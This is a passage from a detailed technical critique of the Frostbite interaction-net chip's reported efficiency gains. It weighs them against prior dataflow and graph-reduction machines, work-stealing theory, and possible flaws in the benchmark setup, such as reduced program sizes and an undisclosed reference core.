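Moving the pixels to an 8 KB memory beside the tile saves 100 pJ, or 4% of the total. Local memory alone therefore saves very little energy in this program if the data already fits in the conventional core's L1 cache. It would save much more if that core often had to use its L2 cache or main memory.

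To match Frostbite's average gain of 4.59, the pixel would have to use at most 507 pJ. Multiplication and local data use 128 pJ of that. This leaves 379 pJ for handling the 30 operations, or about 13 pJ each instead of 70 pJ.

An interaction net can't easily meet that budget if it keeps its nodes in an ordinary memory. For a commutation, HVM2 reads two 64-bit nodes and writes four. Six accesses to an 8 KB memory would take 60 pJ, almost as much as a complete conventional instruction. Frostbite must have a way to use less energy. It might hold the nodes it is working on in registers, or its compiler might pack several arithmetic operations into one interaction. Most of a convolution is arithmetic on plain numbers, which also needs fewer new nodes than a commutation. This explanation could therefore account for a 4.59-fold gain, but the gain would come more from the circuits inside a tile than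 from the properties of interaction nets that the company emphasises.

Frostbite's reported gain on convolution was much larger, at 23.12 times. That reduces the energy budget to 101 pJ per pixel, and ten accesses to an 8 KB memory would use nearly all of it before any multiplication. The tile could use less energy by keeping pixels for reuse, since neighbouring outputs share six of their nine inputs. It would then need only three reads and one write per pixel, which would take 40 pJ. After the multiplications, 33 pJ would remain for everything else the 24 operations require, a little over 1 pJ each. A circuit built only for convolution could achieve that, but it is hard to see how a general-purpose machine that builds and removes nodes could.

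The reference core may have used far more energy than this estimate assumes. If its compiled program ran 100 instructions per pixel instead of 30, Frostbite's energy budget would rise to about 313 pJ, which is still demanding but much more believable. The explanation suits convolution, which is regular and keeps its data local, but it probably doesn't account for the full size of the reported efficiency gain.

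### Earlier machines with explicit dependencies

Engineers have built hardware around explicit dependencies before, but it did not displace conventional processors. Dataflow machines run each instruction when its inputs arrive. Graph-reduction machines store a program as a graph and repeatedly replace parts of it with simpler ones, much as an interaction net does. Both avoided having to find dependencies, but they had to spend effort matching, storing and moving very small pieces of work.

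*The Manchester Prototype Dataflow Computer* (Gurd, Kirkham and Watson, 1985) describes a machine at the University of Manchester in which each value travelled round a ring of hardware in a packet called a token. An addition needed two tokens, which rarely arrived together, so a matching unit stored the first and searched its waiting tokens when the second arrived. Each token also carried a label showing which instruction it was for and which pass through a loop it belonged to. Only 37 of a token's 96 bits held the value and its type. With up to 20 processing units, the prototype ran between one and two million instructions per second.

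Monsoon, a later machine from MIT and Motorola, avoided the search by having the compiler reserve a place in memory for each pair of inputs (Papadopoulos and Culler, *Monsoon*, 1990). The first token to arrive left its value there, and the second picked it up. The first token still took a turn in the pipeline without producing a result.

*Performance Studies of Id on the Monsoon Dataflow System* (Hicks, Chiou, Ang and Arvind, 1993) compared Monsoon with the MIPS R3000, a simple in-order processor. The Monsoon programs were written in Id, a language designed for dataflow, and the R3000 programs were written in C or Fortran.

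| Program | R3000 (million cycles) | One Monsoon processor (million cycles) | Ratio | Speedup with eight Monsoon processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 954 | 1,058 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Paraffins (listing molecules) | 102 | 322 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Gamteb (particle simulation) | 265 | 590 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Simple (fluid simulation) | 1,787 | 4,682 | 2.6 | 6.3 |

The excellent speedups are good evidence that explicit dependencies make parallelism easy to use. But one Monsoon processor needed up to 3.2 times as many cycles as the in-order core for the same job. Eight processors shortened the running time without reducing the total work, so a design like this could be much faster than an in-order core and still use more energy per job.

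Interaction nets make matching simpler because the wire in an active pair leads directly to the partner, without a search. But they don't solve the problem of one input arriving before the other. An addition node has only one principal port, so it generally has to take its two inputs in separate interactions, unless the second number is already stored in the node.

ALICE, which Darlington and Reeve designed at Imperial College London in the early 1980s, kept its graph in a shared pool of packets. Processors fetched packets through a switching network, rewrote them and sent the results back, so any processor could work on any part of the graph, but none had its data nearby. For this reason, Flagship, a later project that built on ALICE, gave each processor its own memory.

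GRIP, designed at University College London by Peyton Jones, Clack, Salkild and Hardie (1987), had a similar problem. It had up to 80 ordinary microprocessors on 20 circuit boards that shared a bus. Its memory units could operate on whole graph nodes, which reduced the number of messages on the bus. The system still worked best when tasks were large, because sending a small one to another processor could take longer than doing it locally.

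**Storing.** The Reduceron, a single graph-reduction processor built on an FPGA at the University of York, is more encouraging for Frostbite. A conventional core builds the nodes of a function one memory write at a time. The Reduceron has several wide memories that work in parallel, so it can read a function's definition, fetch its arguments and write several new nodes in one cycle. *The Reduceron Reconfigured* (Naylor and Runciman, 2010) reports that it completed an average of 0.55 function calls per cycle.

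At 96 MHz, the Reduceron was roughly four times slower than a 3 GHz Intel processor running programs compiled by the Haskell compiler GHC. The Intel processor's clock was 31 times as fast, so the Reduceron did about eight times as much work per cycle. This shows that much of the slowness of graph rewriting in software comes from using unsuitable instructions. It doesn't prove that the Reduceron used less energy per function call, since wide memories also switch more wires per cycle.

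### What Frostbite could do differently

The biggest change since the 1980s is that nodes travel shorter distances. GRIP moved nodes between circuit boards, whereas a Frostbite quad would be less than a millimetre across if it were square. Moving a node from one tile to the next might take a few picojoules, far less than sending it to another chip. Frostbite can also combine the better ideas from older machines: Flagship's memory beside each processing unit and the Reduceron's circuits that build nodes directly.

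The Reduceron also had to stop regularly to collect unused nodes. An interaction net never needs to do this because it is linear, but linearity requires extra copying.

Ordinary microprocessors also improve more slowly than they did in the 1980s, when they became so much faster each year that an experimental machine could be out of date by the time it worked. A specialised design now has more time before it is out of date. Cores have still become several times faster since the early 2000s, so Architect Labs overstates the slowdown when it says single-core performance has largely stalled since then.

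The older machines' overheads remain, but they are smaller. A quarter of the quad's energy goes to its network and scheduler, which do much the same job as those machines' matching units, packet networks and queues. Architect Labs has made this overhead tolerable, if its figure is right.

### The Electron E1

GamesBeat's *Efficient Computer launches dev kit for processors* reports that the Pittsburgh company offers early-access developers an evaluation kit for its dataflow processor, the Electron E1, both as hardware and in the cloud. Outsiders can therefore measure a real chip, which nobody can yet do with Frostbite.

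The E1 also has a grid of simple tiles, but it uses them very differently. Efficient Computer's *Embedded Processor Architecture for Edge Devices & Embedded Systems* explains that a compiler turns a C or C++ program into a graph whose nodes are operations such as additions and comparisons. The compiler then assigns each operation to a tile and plans the routes between them, keeping connected operations close together where it can. A tile performs its operation whenever its inputs arrive and passes the result straight to the next tile, with no instruction to fetch or decode.

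| | Electron E1 | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|
| What a tile does | The operation that the compiler assigned to it | Any active pair that reaches it |
| Who decides where work happens | The compiler, in advance | The tiles, as the program runs |
| What moves | Values | Values, nodes and active pairs |
| Programming language | C or C++ | Vine |

The E1's approach should use less energy than Frostbite's on a long loop. In a convolution, the E1 can keep the multiplications in place while thousands of pixels pass through them. Frostbite has to build new nodes for each pass, unless its hardware or compiler can reuse them. Frostbite is better suited to recursion, because a net can grow to hold as many function calls as the program makes, while a fixed layout can't give each call its own tiles. Yet Frostbite's gain on recursive Fibonacci was only 1.15 times, so this flexibility seems to use a lot of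 energy.

Efficient Computer advertises "up to 100x" better energy efficiency and up to one trillion operations per second per watt. The second figure equals 1 pJ per operation, which is about what Frostbite would need to reach its convolution score, according to the estimate above. Both are the company's own best-case claims, so the 100-fold figure is better compared with Frostbite's 23.12 than with its average of 4.59.

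*Snafu* (Gobieski and colleagues, 2021) gives a more useful comparison. It describes a small grid, designed at Carnegie Mellon University, that also keeps operations in place. Three of the researchers later founded Efficient Computer. In pre-silicon tests, the design used 81% less energy than a simple RISC-V core, which is about 5.3 times the performance per watt, and ran 9.9 times as fast. The gains in performance per watt and speed are both close to the averages for a Frostbite quad. Gains of this size over a small core are therefore believable for a design that removes most instruction handling. But Snafu keeps its operations in place, while Frostbite would have to achieve nearly as much while creating, moving and deleting operations as it runs.

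## The case that small parallel tiles explain the gain

A quad has four tiles, while the reference is a single core. That difference could explain much of the quad's speed, but not its reported performance per watt or per area. Four identical cores running a program that divides perfectly do four times as much work per second as one core, but they also draw four times the power and cover four times the area, so both ratios stay the same. In practice both get slightly worse, because the cores need wires between them and some way to share out the work.

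Parallel hardware can save energy if each unit runs more slowly. *Low-Power CMOS Digital Design* (Chandrakasan, Sheng and Brodersen, 1992) gives the example of duplicating a small arithmetic circuit and halving the clock rate of both copies. The slower clock allows the supply voltage to drop from 5 volts to 2.9, and the pair does the same work per second with 36% of the power, but it takes 3.4 times the area. Performance per watt is 2.8 times as high, while performance per area falls to less than a third. Frostbite's reported gain is larger per area than per watt, so this trade-off can't be the main explanation.

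Tiles can also save power by sharing hardware. Suppose the shared parts of a quad, such as its L3 cache nodes, draw 20 milliwatts whenever a program is running, and each busy tile draws another 15. One tile would then draw 35 milliwatts in total and four would draw 80, so four tiles would do four times the work for about 2.3 times the power, or 1.75 times the performance per watt. The real split between shared and separate power is unknown, so this effect could be large or negligible.

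### What a smaller core usually gains

Parallel tiles are a more promising explanation if each tile is also small and uses little power. *Thousand Core Chips* (Borkar, 2007) describes a rule of thumb, named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, that a core's speed grows roughly with the square root of its area. A core four times as large is about twice as fast, so four small cores in the same space do about twice as much work as the large one if the program keeps all of them busy.

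From the areas that Faisal gives, a tile with its share of the L3 nodes takes 0.792 / 4 = 0.198 mm². The reference core is about 4.5 times as large. Pollack's rule would make a tile 1/√4.5, or 0.47 times, as fast as the core. If power also grew in proportion to area, the quad would compare with the reference core as follows:

| | Quad by Pollack's rule | Quad from the reported ratios |
|---|---|---|
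| Speed of one tile | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Speed of the quad | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| Performance per area | 2.1 | 8.77 |
| Performance per watt | 2.1 | 4.59 |

On this estimate, small parallel tiles could account for a factor of about 2 in each ratio. Something else would have to explain the remaining factors of 2.2 per watt and 4.1 per area. The factor of 2 may itself be too high, because Pollack's rule describes successive generations of large cores, whose extra area went into features such as circuits that reorder instructions. A simple in-order core has fewer of these to leave out.

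### How a tile could do twice the work of a core

For the quad to be 7.8 times as fast as the reference core, each tile must do about 1.9 times the core's work in less than a quarter of its area, assuming all four tiles are always busy. If only three are busy on average, each busy tile must do 2.6 times the core's work. Each tile's share of the power, taken as a quarter of the quad's estimated total, is 42% of what the reference core draws.

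How hard this is depends on the reference core's clock rate, which Faisal does not give. The table assumes that Frostbite runs at 500 MHz, as in its final layout, and that the reference core completes 0.94 instructions per cycle, the average Fu and colleagues found for the dual-issue CVA6S+.

| Clock of the reference core | Work per cycle of one tile, relative to the core | Equivalent instructions per cycle |
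|---|---|---|
| 500 MHz | 1.9 times | 1.8 |
| 1,000 MHz | 3.9 times | 3.6 |
| 1,480 MHz | 5.7 times | 5.4 |

The last row uses the clock rate of VerCore, the simple in-order processor that Verkor.io's agent designed in a 7 nm kit. A well-designed tile could plausibly do the equivalent of 1.8 instructions per cycle. Averaging the equivalent of 5.4 in 0.198 mm², on programs as varied as JSON parsing and matrix multiplication, would be very surprising. So the speed estimate is much easier to believe if Architect Labs ran the reference core at a clock rate similar to Frostbite's.

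A tile might reach the higher rates by working on several interactions at once, either by keeping a different one in each stage of a pipeline or by using several circuits that each rewrite a separate active pair. Neither design needs complicated checks, because active pairs never share a node. The main limit is memory, since each circuit has to read old nodes and write new ones. The Reduceron's wide parallel memories let it complete 0.55 function calls per cycle, which suggests that one small processor can do the equivalent of several conventional instructions per cycle on programs made of function calls. Neither Faisal nor TechSpot reports Frostbite's interactions per cycle, which would show whether its tiles do something similar.

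More arithmetic hardware could also help. The Next Platform's *NextSilicon Takes Aim At CPUs And GPUs With “Maverick-2” Dataflow Engine* quotes Ilan Tayari, co-founder of the chip company NextSilicon, as saying that arithmetic units take up about 2% of a typical CPU. NextSilicon sells an alternative to CPUs, so it has an interest in a low figure, and the share is probably higher in a small in-order core. Suppose it is 5% in the reference core, or 0.045 mm². The same units would then take up 23% of a tile, and the quad could hold four full sets while still being smaller than the core, which has one. This could greatly speed up matrix multiplication or convolution, but it would do little for JSON parsing, in which the arithmetic is trivial.

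A tile would also look faster if the reference core ran badly compiled programs. If better compilation doubled the core's speed, the tile's speed advantage would disappear.

### What the theory of work stealing guarantees

The tiles help only when they have work to do, so a tile that runs out of active pairs takes some from a neighbour. Blumofe and Leiserson (1999) proved in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* that a scheme of this kind is close to the best possible for a large class of programs.

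Blumofe and Leiserson's result uses two properties of a program: its work, T₁, which is the time one processor needs to run it, and its critical path, T∞, which is the time it would take with unlimited processors. With P processors, no scheduler can take less time than T∞, or less than T₁/P, because the processors can do at most P steps of work at once. Blumofe and Leiserson proved that work stealing takes an expected time of T₁/P + O(T∞), where O(T∞) is at most a constant multiple of T∞. If a program has much more parallelism than the machine has processors, T₁/P is much larger than the second term and the speedup is nearly P.

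In their scheme, each processor works on its newest task, and an idle processor tries to take the oldest task from another chosen at random. The expected number of these attempts is at most proportional to P × T∞, where P is the number of processors and T∞ is the length of the critical path. This limit stays the same for a program with ten times as many interactions and the same critical path. P processors also need at most P times as much memory as one, which matters for tiles with small local memories. A machine that expanded every branch of a search at once could need far more.

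Frostbite doesn't exactly meet the conditions of the proof. Blumofe and Leiserson assume that a task sends its results only to the task that created it, but an interaction net can pass half-finished values to any node. *Thread Scheduling for Multiprogrammed Multiprocessors* (Arora, Blumofe and Plaxton, 1998) proved a similar limit on running time without that assumption. It is harder to drop the assumption that idle processors choose at random where to take work from, because random choice gives every waiting task a fair chance of being taken. Frostbite's tiles take work only from their neighbours, though this hardly matters in a quad, where each tile borders two of the other three.

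In *Cilk* (1995), Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues tested the theory on a parallel computer with up to 256 processors. They found that the work and the critical path predicted running times accurately. In their fits, the constant multiplying the critical path was between about 1 and 1.5.

### The limits for the five-queens search

The five-queens net takes 3,183 interactions (T₁) and has a critical path of 262 (T∞). Suppose every interaction takes one step, moving work takes no time, and no tile is idle while an active pair is waiting. If some of the P tiles are idle during a step, there are fewer than P active pairs, so the tiles rewrite all of them and shorten the remaining critical path by one. There can be at most T∞ such steps, and each completes at least one interaction. Every other step completes P interactions, so the total number of steps is at most (T₁ − T∞)/P + T∞.

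For four tiles, that gives 2,921 / 4 + 262, or about 992 steps. The fewest possible is 3,183 / 4, or about 796.

| Tiles | Fewest steps possible | Most steps needed | Speedup over one tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 796 | 992 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| 16 | 262 | 445 | 7.2 to 12.1 |

Even this tiny search would therefore keep a quad's tiles busy at least 80% of the time. Communication would lower the speedups. If the running time were T₁/P + 1.5T∞, as in the least favourable of the Cilk fits, the speedup would be 2.7 on four tiles and 5.4 on sixteen.

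The search is also small enough for thefts to add significant overhead. P × T∞ is 1,048 for four tiles, so if the constant in the theory were 1, there could be one attempted theft for every three interactions. The test set includes n-queens, and a larger board would have far more interactions without a much longer critical path, so there would be fewer thefts per interaction.

These speedups compare a quad with one tile, so parallelism can contribute at most a factor of four. The remaining factor of 1.9 in the estimated 7.8 must come from the tiles themselves or from the test.

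### Earlier hardware for sharing work

*Carbon* (Kumar, Hughes and Nguyen, 2007) proposed moving task queues and work stealing from software into hardware. In simulations of a 64-core processor running programs with small tasks, the hardware scheduler was on average 68% faster than the best software scheduler on parallel loops and 109% faster on programs that create tasks as they run. Software scheduling had left many cores waiting for work. The cores were the same in both cases, so the gain came only from handing out tasks with less overhead.

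*An Architectural Framework for Accelerating Dynamic Parallel Algorithms on Reconfigurable Hardware* (Chen, Srinath and colleagues, 2018) describes a design closer to Frostbite. It puts many copies of a circuit generated for a particular program on an FPGA and lets idle copies steal tasks from busy ones. On average, it was 24.1 times as fast as one out-of-order core, and 4.5 times as fast and 11.8 times as energy-efficient as an eight-core processor. This shows that a design with hardware work stealing can use much less energy. But each circuit was built for one program and had no instructions to fetch, which probably accounts for most of the saving.

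Hardware work stealing is therefore a credible way to keep four tiles busy with very small pieces of work. But Carbon's gains were in speed, relative to the same hardware with a slower scheduler. Architect Labs instead compared its quad with a single core, which has no work to share and so no scheduling overhead to remove.

### How much energy powering down saves

An idle tile that stayed on would keep its clock running, and clock distribution takes 41% of the quad's energy. Suppose, then, that an idle tile draws 40% of a busy tile's power if it stays on, and 5% if it powers down and only leaks. The table shows how much energy idle tiles would add to what the busy tiles use in the slowest schedule above for the five-queens search.

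| Program | Tiles | Extra energy, idle tiles left on | Extra energy, idle tiles powered down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough work for every tile | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Five queens | 4 | 10% | 1% |
| Five queens | 16 | 49% | 6% |
| One active pair at a time | 4 | 120% | 15% |

The feature makes no difference to programs that can keep every tile busy, such as convolution, where Frostbite reports its largest gain. It matters most for sequential programs, where it would nearly double performance per watt. Four of the 25 test programs are sequential. If removing the feature cut performance per watt by a factor of 1.9 on those four and didn't affect the others, the average gain would be about 4.1 instead of 4.59. If the three branching programs also ran on one tile and lost the same factor, the average would be about 3.8.

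These savings are an upper estimate, because the tiles also need energy to check for work, shut down and wake up. A tile that wakes every few cycles may save nothing. In *Energy-Efficient Work-Stealing Language Runtimes*, Ribic and Liu (2014) tried a related idea in software, slowing processor cores whose work was less urgent. They saved 11–12% of the energy on average and lost 3–4% of the speed.

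Powering down idle tiles is even less valuable in a comparison with the single reference core, because it only saves energy that the quad's extra tiles would otherwise use. At best, it makes the quad as efficient as one tile working alone. But the reference core uses energy while it waits for memory, so a tile that can sleep through similar waits would have an advantage over it.

### Why Fibonacci gained so little

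The recursive Fibonacci program has the lowest performance per watt of all 25 programs, at 1.15 times the reference core's, but it should be among the best if parallel tiles were the main source of the efficiency gain. Calculating the 20th Fibonacci number takes 21,891 calls in a tree about 20 calls deep, an average of more than 1,000 calls per level, so four tiles would almost never run out of work. Tiles would also rarely need to steal work from each other, because a tile that steals an old call gets a large branch of the tree.

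When every tile is busy, a quad's performance per watt depends almost entirely on how much energy each tile uses per unit of work. On Fibonacci, a tile uses almost as much as the reference core. The network and scheduler can't account for much of this, because they use 26% of the quad's energy on average, and removing all of that would raise the performance-per-watt ratio only from 1.15 to about 1.55.

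The speed looks better. The earlier estimate that a quad runs at 1.9 times the reference core's speed makes each of its four tiles about half as fast as the core. Pollack's rule predicts almost exactly that for tiles of this size. The match could easily be a coincidence, but it is consistent with a quad performing like four ordinary small cores on Fibonacci.

The Cilk experiments show the same gap between speed and energy more clearly. Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues also ran a recursive Fibonacci program in which every call became a separate task. It ran nearly 32 times as fast on 32 processors as on one. But on one processor it took more than eight times as long as an ordinary C version, because creating a task and returning its result took far more instructions than a function call. The 32 processors were therefore only 3.7 times as fast as one processor running the C version, and used more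 than eight times as much processor time in total. If energy use was proportional to processor time, performance per watt was less than an eighth of the C version's.

Frigo, Leiserson and Randall (1998), in *The Implementation of the Cilk-5 Multithreaded Language*, later reduced the overhead of creating a task in software to between two and six times that of a C function call. By comparison, Frostbite's result on Fibonacci is respectable. It breaks even, which means it can treat tiny calls as parallel work without using more energy than a core that runs them one after another.

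Moving even tiny tasks between tiles takes energy. Frostbite has to move at least two nodes to take an active pair from another tile. If each node is 64 bits, that means two reads and two writes, or about 40 pJ by Horowitz's 45 nm figures for an 8 KB memory, assuming a write takes as much energy as a read. A commutation needs about 60 pJ for its own memory accesses, so one moved from another tile would use about 1.7 times as much memory energy as a local one, before counting the wires between tiles. If one interaction in ten moved, memory energy would rise by about 7%, a small increase for keeping a tile busy. If most of them moved, the quad could finish sooner than a single tile but use more energy.

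Fibonacci may also have been an unusually hard comparison for Frostbite. Compilers such as GCC often copy several levels of a recursive function into one another, which removes many of the calls. If the reference core's program was compiled this way and Frostbite's was not, the tiles made more calls to reach the same answer and used less energy per call than the ratio suggests.

### What the sequential programs could show

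The most useful evidence would be the results for the four programs that Architect Labs classes as sequential: the biquad audio filter, SHA-256, Huffman coding and the Kalman filter. Parallel tiles should help these least. If a program kept only one tile busy, that tile was as efficient as the quad's average suggests, and the other three each drew 5% of the busy tile's power, the quad would be 1.9 times as fast as the reference core. It would have only 2.2 times the core's performance per area, because the idle tiles still take up space, but about 4.0 times its performance per watt, nearly as high as on parallel programs.

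The sequential results could therefore substitute for the missing single-tile ablation. A score near 4 would suggest that the gain comes from something inside the tile or from the test conditions, while a score near 1 would suggest that it comes from using several tiles at once.

Fibonacci has the lowest score, at 1.15 times the reference core's performance per watt, so all four sequential programs must score at least that high. This is the reverse of what this explanation predicts, because Fibonacci has abundant parallelism and the sequential programs were chosen for having little.

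The group isn't purely sequential, however. A biquad filter multiplies three input samples and two earlier outputs by fixed weights, and a machine can do the three input multiplications in advance. Each round of SHA-256 contains several additions that don't depend on each other, and a Kalman filter spends much of its time on small matrix calculations. High scores on these three could therefore still come partly from parallelism. Huffman decoding would be a cleaner test, because codes vary in length and a simple decoder has to finish one before it can locate the next. If the Huffman program is a decoder, a score near 4 would be strong evidence that a quad's efficiency doesn't come from having four tiles.

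## The case that the test conditions explain much of the gain

Two of Frostbite's results are hard to explain by design alone. The convolution score leaves only about 1 pJ for handling each operation, and each tile seems to do nearly twice the work of a core more than four times its size. A simpler explanation is that the reference core performed poorly in the test. If it ran slow code or ran at an inefficient clock rate, almost any competing design would look good by comparison.

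Most of the published criticism so far comes from journalists. TechSpot's Zo Ahmed called the rival core modest and pointed out that the average relies on programs the agents used to tune the design. Faisal wrote that Frostbite beat "a specific, undisclosed baseline in simulation". Both are right, but how much their points matter depends on details of the test, some of which can be roughly quantified.

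### A small core as the opponent

Architect Labs argues against large multicore processors such as NVIDIA's Vera. Vera's cores can take in ten instructions per cycle, according to xpu.pub's article on NextSilicon's Arbel processor, while the reference core can take in two. The test therefore provides little evidence about the processors the company hopes to replace.

Fu and colleagues give figures for three RISC-V cores in the same 22 nm process. CVA6S+ is the closest of them to the reference core.

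| | CVA6 | CVA6S+ | C910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Single-issue, in-order | Dual-issue, in-order | Three-wide, out-of-order |
| Average instructions per cycle | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| Clock rate, near the maximum (MHz) | 900 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Million instructions per second | 630 | 846 | 2,093 |
| Area at 900 MHz (CVA6 = 1) | 1 | 1.06 | 1.75 |

The C910 is about 2.5 times as fast as CVA6S+ at these clock rates. If a quad is 7.8 times as fast as a core like CVA6S+, it would be about three times as fast as the C910. A laptop core that averaged four instructions per cycle at 4 GHz would complete 16,000 million instructions per second. If the reference core averaged 0.94 instructions per cycle at 500 MHz to 1 GHz, a quad would do the equivalent of 3,700 to 7,300 million per second, so the laptop core would be two to four times as fast.

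Small cores are often more energy-efficient than large ones. If every large core used four or five times as much energy per instruction as a small one, as the Cortex-A15 does compared with the Cortex-A7, Frostbite's advantage over large cores would be about 20-fold.

Not all large cores are that inefficient. *PIMID* (2026) describes a simulator for processors placed close to memory. In one of its tests, breadth-first search (also one of Frostbite's held-out programs) took 8.1 million cycles on an in-order core and 3.8 million on an out-of-order one. Across the tests, the more complex cores drew more power but generally used less energy because they finished sooner. Fu and colleagues' C910 also did more work per joule than CVA6S+ in designs meant to run above 500 MHz.

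The reference core's clock rate may therefore matter more than its size. Frostbite's layout runs at a relaxed 500 MHz. If Architect Labs ran the reference core close to its maximum speed, that core would have used more energy per instruction than necessary, as CVA6S+ did. But a high reference clock can't also explain the speed result, which it would make harder to believe.

The unnamed reference core could also be weak at the kind of work Frostbite was tested on. CVA6S+ is usually faster than CVA6, but on a floating-point simulation of moving bodies it completed 0.35 instructions per cycle, against CVA6's 0.47. Its extra arithmetic unit competes with the floating-point unit for the same route to the registers. Several of Frostbite's test programs, including the Kalman filter, probably use a lot of floating-point arithmetic, so a similar flaw in the reference core would raise Frostbite's scores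 on them.

The company has legal reasons for not naming the core it compared with Frostbite, but it could still add a second core to the comparison. CVA6 and CVA6S+ are open source, so anyone can run them through the same tools as Frostbite and publish the results. *The Cost of Application-Class Processing* (Zaruba and Benini, 2019) also analyses the power of CVA6, then called Ariane, using measurements from manufactured chips.

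### Programs 64 times smaller

Architect Labs shrank the fast Fourier transform (FFT), radix sort and LU programs to a sixty-fourth of their SPLASH-2 size. The table's totals are based on the standard sizes in Woo and colleagues' 1995 paper on SPLASH-2, and on the assumption that the factor of 64 applies to the number of data items. They include the second arrays that the FFT and the sort need, and the FFT's table of constants.

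| Program | Standard size | Data | Reduced size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 65,536 points | 3 MB | 1,024 points | 48 KB |
| Radix sort | 1,048,576 keys | 8 MB | 16,384 keys | 128 KB |
| LU | 512 × 512 matrix | 2 MB | 64 × 64 matrix | 32 KB |

A quad probably has about 1 MB of memory, so none of the standard versions would fit, but all the reduced ones would. A net might need more space than these figures suggest. For instance, if it stored the keys in a binary tree with 8-byte nodes, they would take about twice as much space as in an ordinary array. Even so, the reduced sort would fit easily.

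The reduced sizes hide the energy of main memory, which is the same for any processor that makes the same accesses. Suppose the reference core uses 100 units of energy on a program whose data fits on the chip, and the quad uses 21.8. Main-memory accesses then add the same amount to both:

| Energy added by main memory | Reference core | Quad | Frostbite's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 21.8 | 4.59 times |
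| 25 | 125 | 46.8 | 2.67 times |
| 50 | 150 | 71.8 | 2.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 121.8 | 1.64 times |

An addition of 50 units is realistic for the standard FFT, which has about 524,000 basic steps. At 20 instructions per step and Horowitz's 70 pJ per instruction, those steps would use about 730 microjoules. Reading the 1 MB of points from main memory and writing them back once would use at least 340 microjoules, 46% as much, and the program may need to do this several times. Architect Labs could leave main memory out of its power figures, as many comparisons of cores do, but a user's system would still use that energy.

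Small programs help the reference core too. The LU matrix fits in many L1 caches, and a modest L2 cache would hold the data for the other two programs. With larger data, an in-order core would spend much of its time waiting for main memory, whereas a tile could perhaps work on other active pairs. Fu and colleagues found that the C910's lead was largest when programs accessed memory irregularly, because it could keep more requests in progress at once. Frostbite might benefit in the same way, so its speed advantage could grow with larger data even as its energy advantage shrank.

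The reference core would lose the benefit of small programs if its caches were empty at the start. The reduced FFT has 768 cache blocks of data. If fetching each one took 100 cycles, the core would wait for about 77,000 cycles, on top of roughly 109,000 for the calculation. A quad that started with the net already in its tiles would avoid a similar wait. Fu and colleagues dealt with this by running most of their programs once to fill the caches before measuring. Architect Labs could easily take the same precaution, which matters most for programs this small.

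### What code the reference core ran

Neither Faisal nor TechSpot reports which language, compiler or settings Architect Labs used for the reference core. The comparison would have a serious problem if that core ran interaction nets through a software runtime. nilscrm, the developer who planned to design computers for interaction nets, warns that conventional hardware runs them with a significant penalty and that its caches work poorly for them. HVM2 was about five times slower than compiled Haskell on one thread, and a slowdown of that size would account for the whole 4.59-fold gain.

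This probably didn't happen. Architect Labs illustrates the difference between the two models with a C++ program, and SPLASH-2's programs are written in C, so the team had conventional code to start from. But publishing the source code would remove the doubt.

Vector instructions are a more likely problem. A vector instruction applies the same operation to several numbers at once, typically four 32-bit numbers in a small core. In the earlier estimate for convolution, the reference core used 2,328 pJ per pixel. If it processed four pixels at a time, and handling a vector instruction took no more energy than handling an ordinary one, the figure would change as follows:

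| Item | One pixel at a time (pJ per pixel) | Four at a time (pJ per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling instructions | 2,100 | 525 |
| Reading pixels and storing the result | 200 | 100 |
| Multiplying | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 2,328 | 653 |

That is 3.6 times less energy. If the reference core had vector instructions but the test didn't use them, using them would cut Frostbite's convolution score from 23.12 to about 6.5. That gain is still large, but it wouldn't require extraordinary efficiency inside a tile. If the core doesn't have vector instructions, the test was fair to that core but is less informative about phones and laptops, whose cores nearly all have them.

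The effect on the average would be smaller. Five of the 15 held-out programs probably consist mostly of regular arithmetic on arrays: convolution, principal component analysis, "emeans", LU solve and finite element analysis. If vector instructions cut the reference core's energy use to a third on each of these, the held-out average would fall from 3.83 to about 2.7. Special instructions for SHA-256, which many Arm and x86 cores have, would matter even less. If they cut the core's energy use on the SHA-256 program to a tenth, the average for all 25 programs would fall from 4.59 to about 4.2.

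Poor compilation could slow every program, often by several times if the code is compiled without optimization, although an experienced team is unlikely to make that mistake. The agents were also free to improve Frostbite's compiler while they tuned the chip, whereas the reference core presumably used a standard one. That isn't necessarily an advantage for Frostbite, because a compiler for a new instruction set lacks the decades of work that have gone into compilers such as GCC and LLVM.

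### Whether the figures include the caches

Published figures for small cores don't always treat caches consistently. The University of Edinburgh lists an area of 0.04 mm² for its EnCore processor in a 65 nm process, excluding the caches, but the power figures beside it include two 8 KB caches. At about 0.5 square micrometres per bit, typical for that process, the caches' memory cells alone would add about 0.07 mm². Comparing the listed area with that of a core that includes its caches would therefore understate EnCore's size by more than half.

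The reference core's area of 0.895 mm² probably includes its caches, and some of that memory may be unnecessary for such small programs. If the core has a 512 KB L2 cache that takes up 0.23 mm², for example, removing it without changing the core's speed would reduce the area to 0.665 mm² and Frostbite's advantage in performance per area from 8.77 to 6.5 times. The core would also leak less current. But the area of a Frostbite quad includes four L3 nodes, which may be just as underused, so removing the spare memory from both designs might leave the ratio roughly unchanged.

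Fu and colleagues found that adding a second issue slot to CVA6 increased its area by 16.5% excluding the caches but only 6% including them, because the 64 KB instruction and data caches take up much of the core.

### The tuned programs and the later additions

Tuning may have raised the average on the search set to 6.02, but it can't directly explain the average of 3.83 on the held-out set, which is still a large gain.

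The company's account of the held-out set is inconsistent, however. Architect Labs refers to "25 initially chosen workloads" in the abstract of its announcement, but writes further down that the team added five of them later: the Kalman filter, principal component analysis, finite element analysis, LU solve and LZ4 decompression. The initial set therefore had 20 programs, ten of them held out. ITBear's energy breakdown also covers 20 programs, which suggests that the team added the five late, when the design was already far enough along for detailed measurements.

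A team that has seen early results can add programs that suit its design, even without meaning to. The published averages limit how much this could have helped. If the five new programs averaged 6, the original ten would have averaged 3.1. If the five averaged 10, which would be remarkable, the original ten would still have averaged 2.4.

The choice of programs doesn't look especially favourable either. Architect Labs classifies the Kalman filter as sequential and LZ4 as branching, and a team looking for high scores would more likely have added image filters. Scores for each of the five programs would settle whether the choice was favourable.

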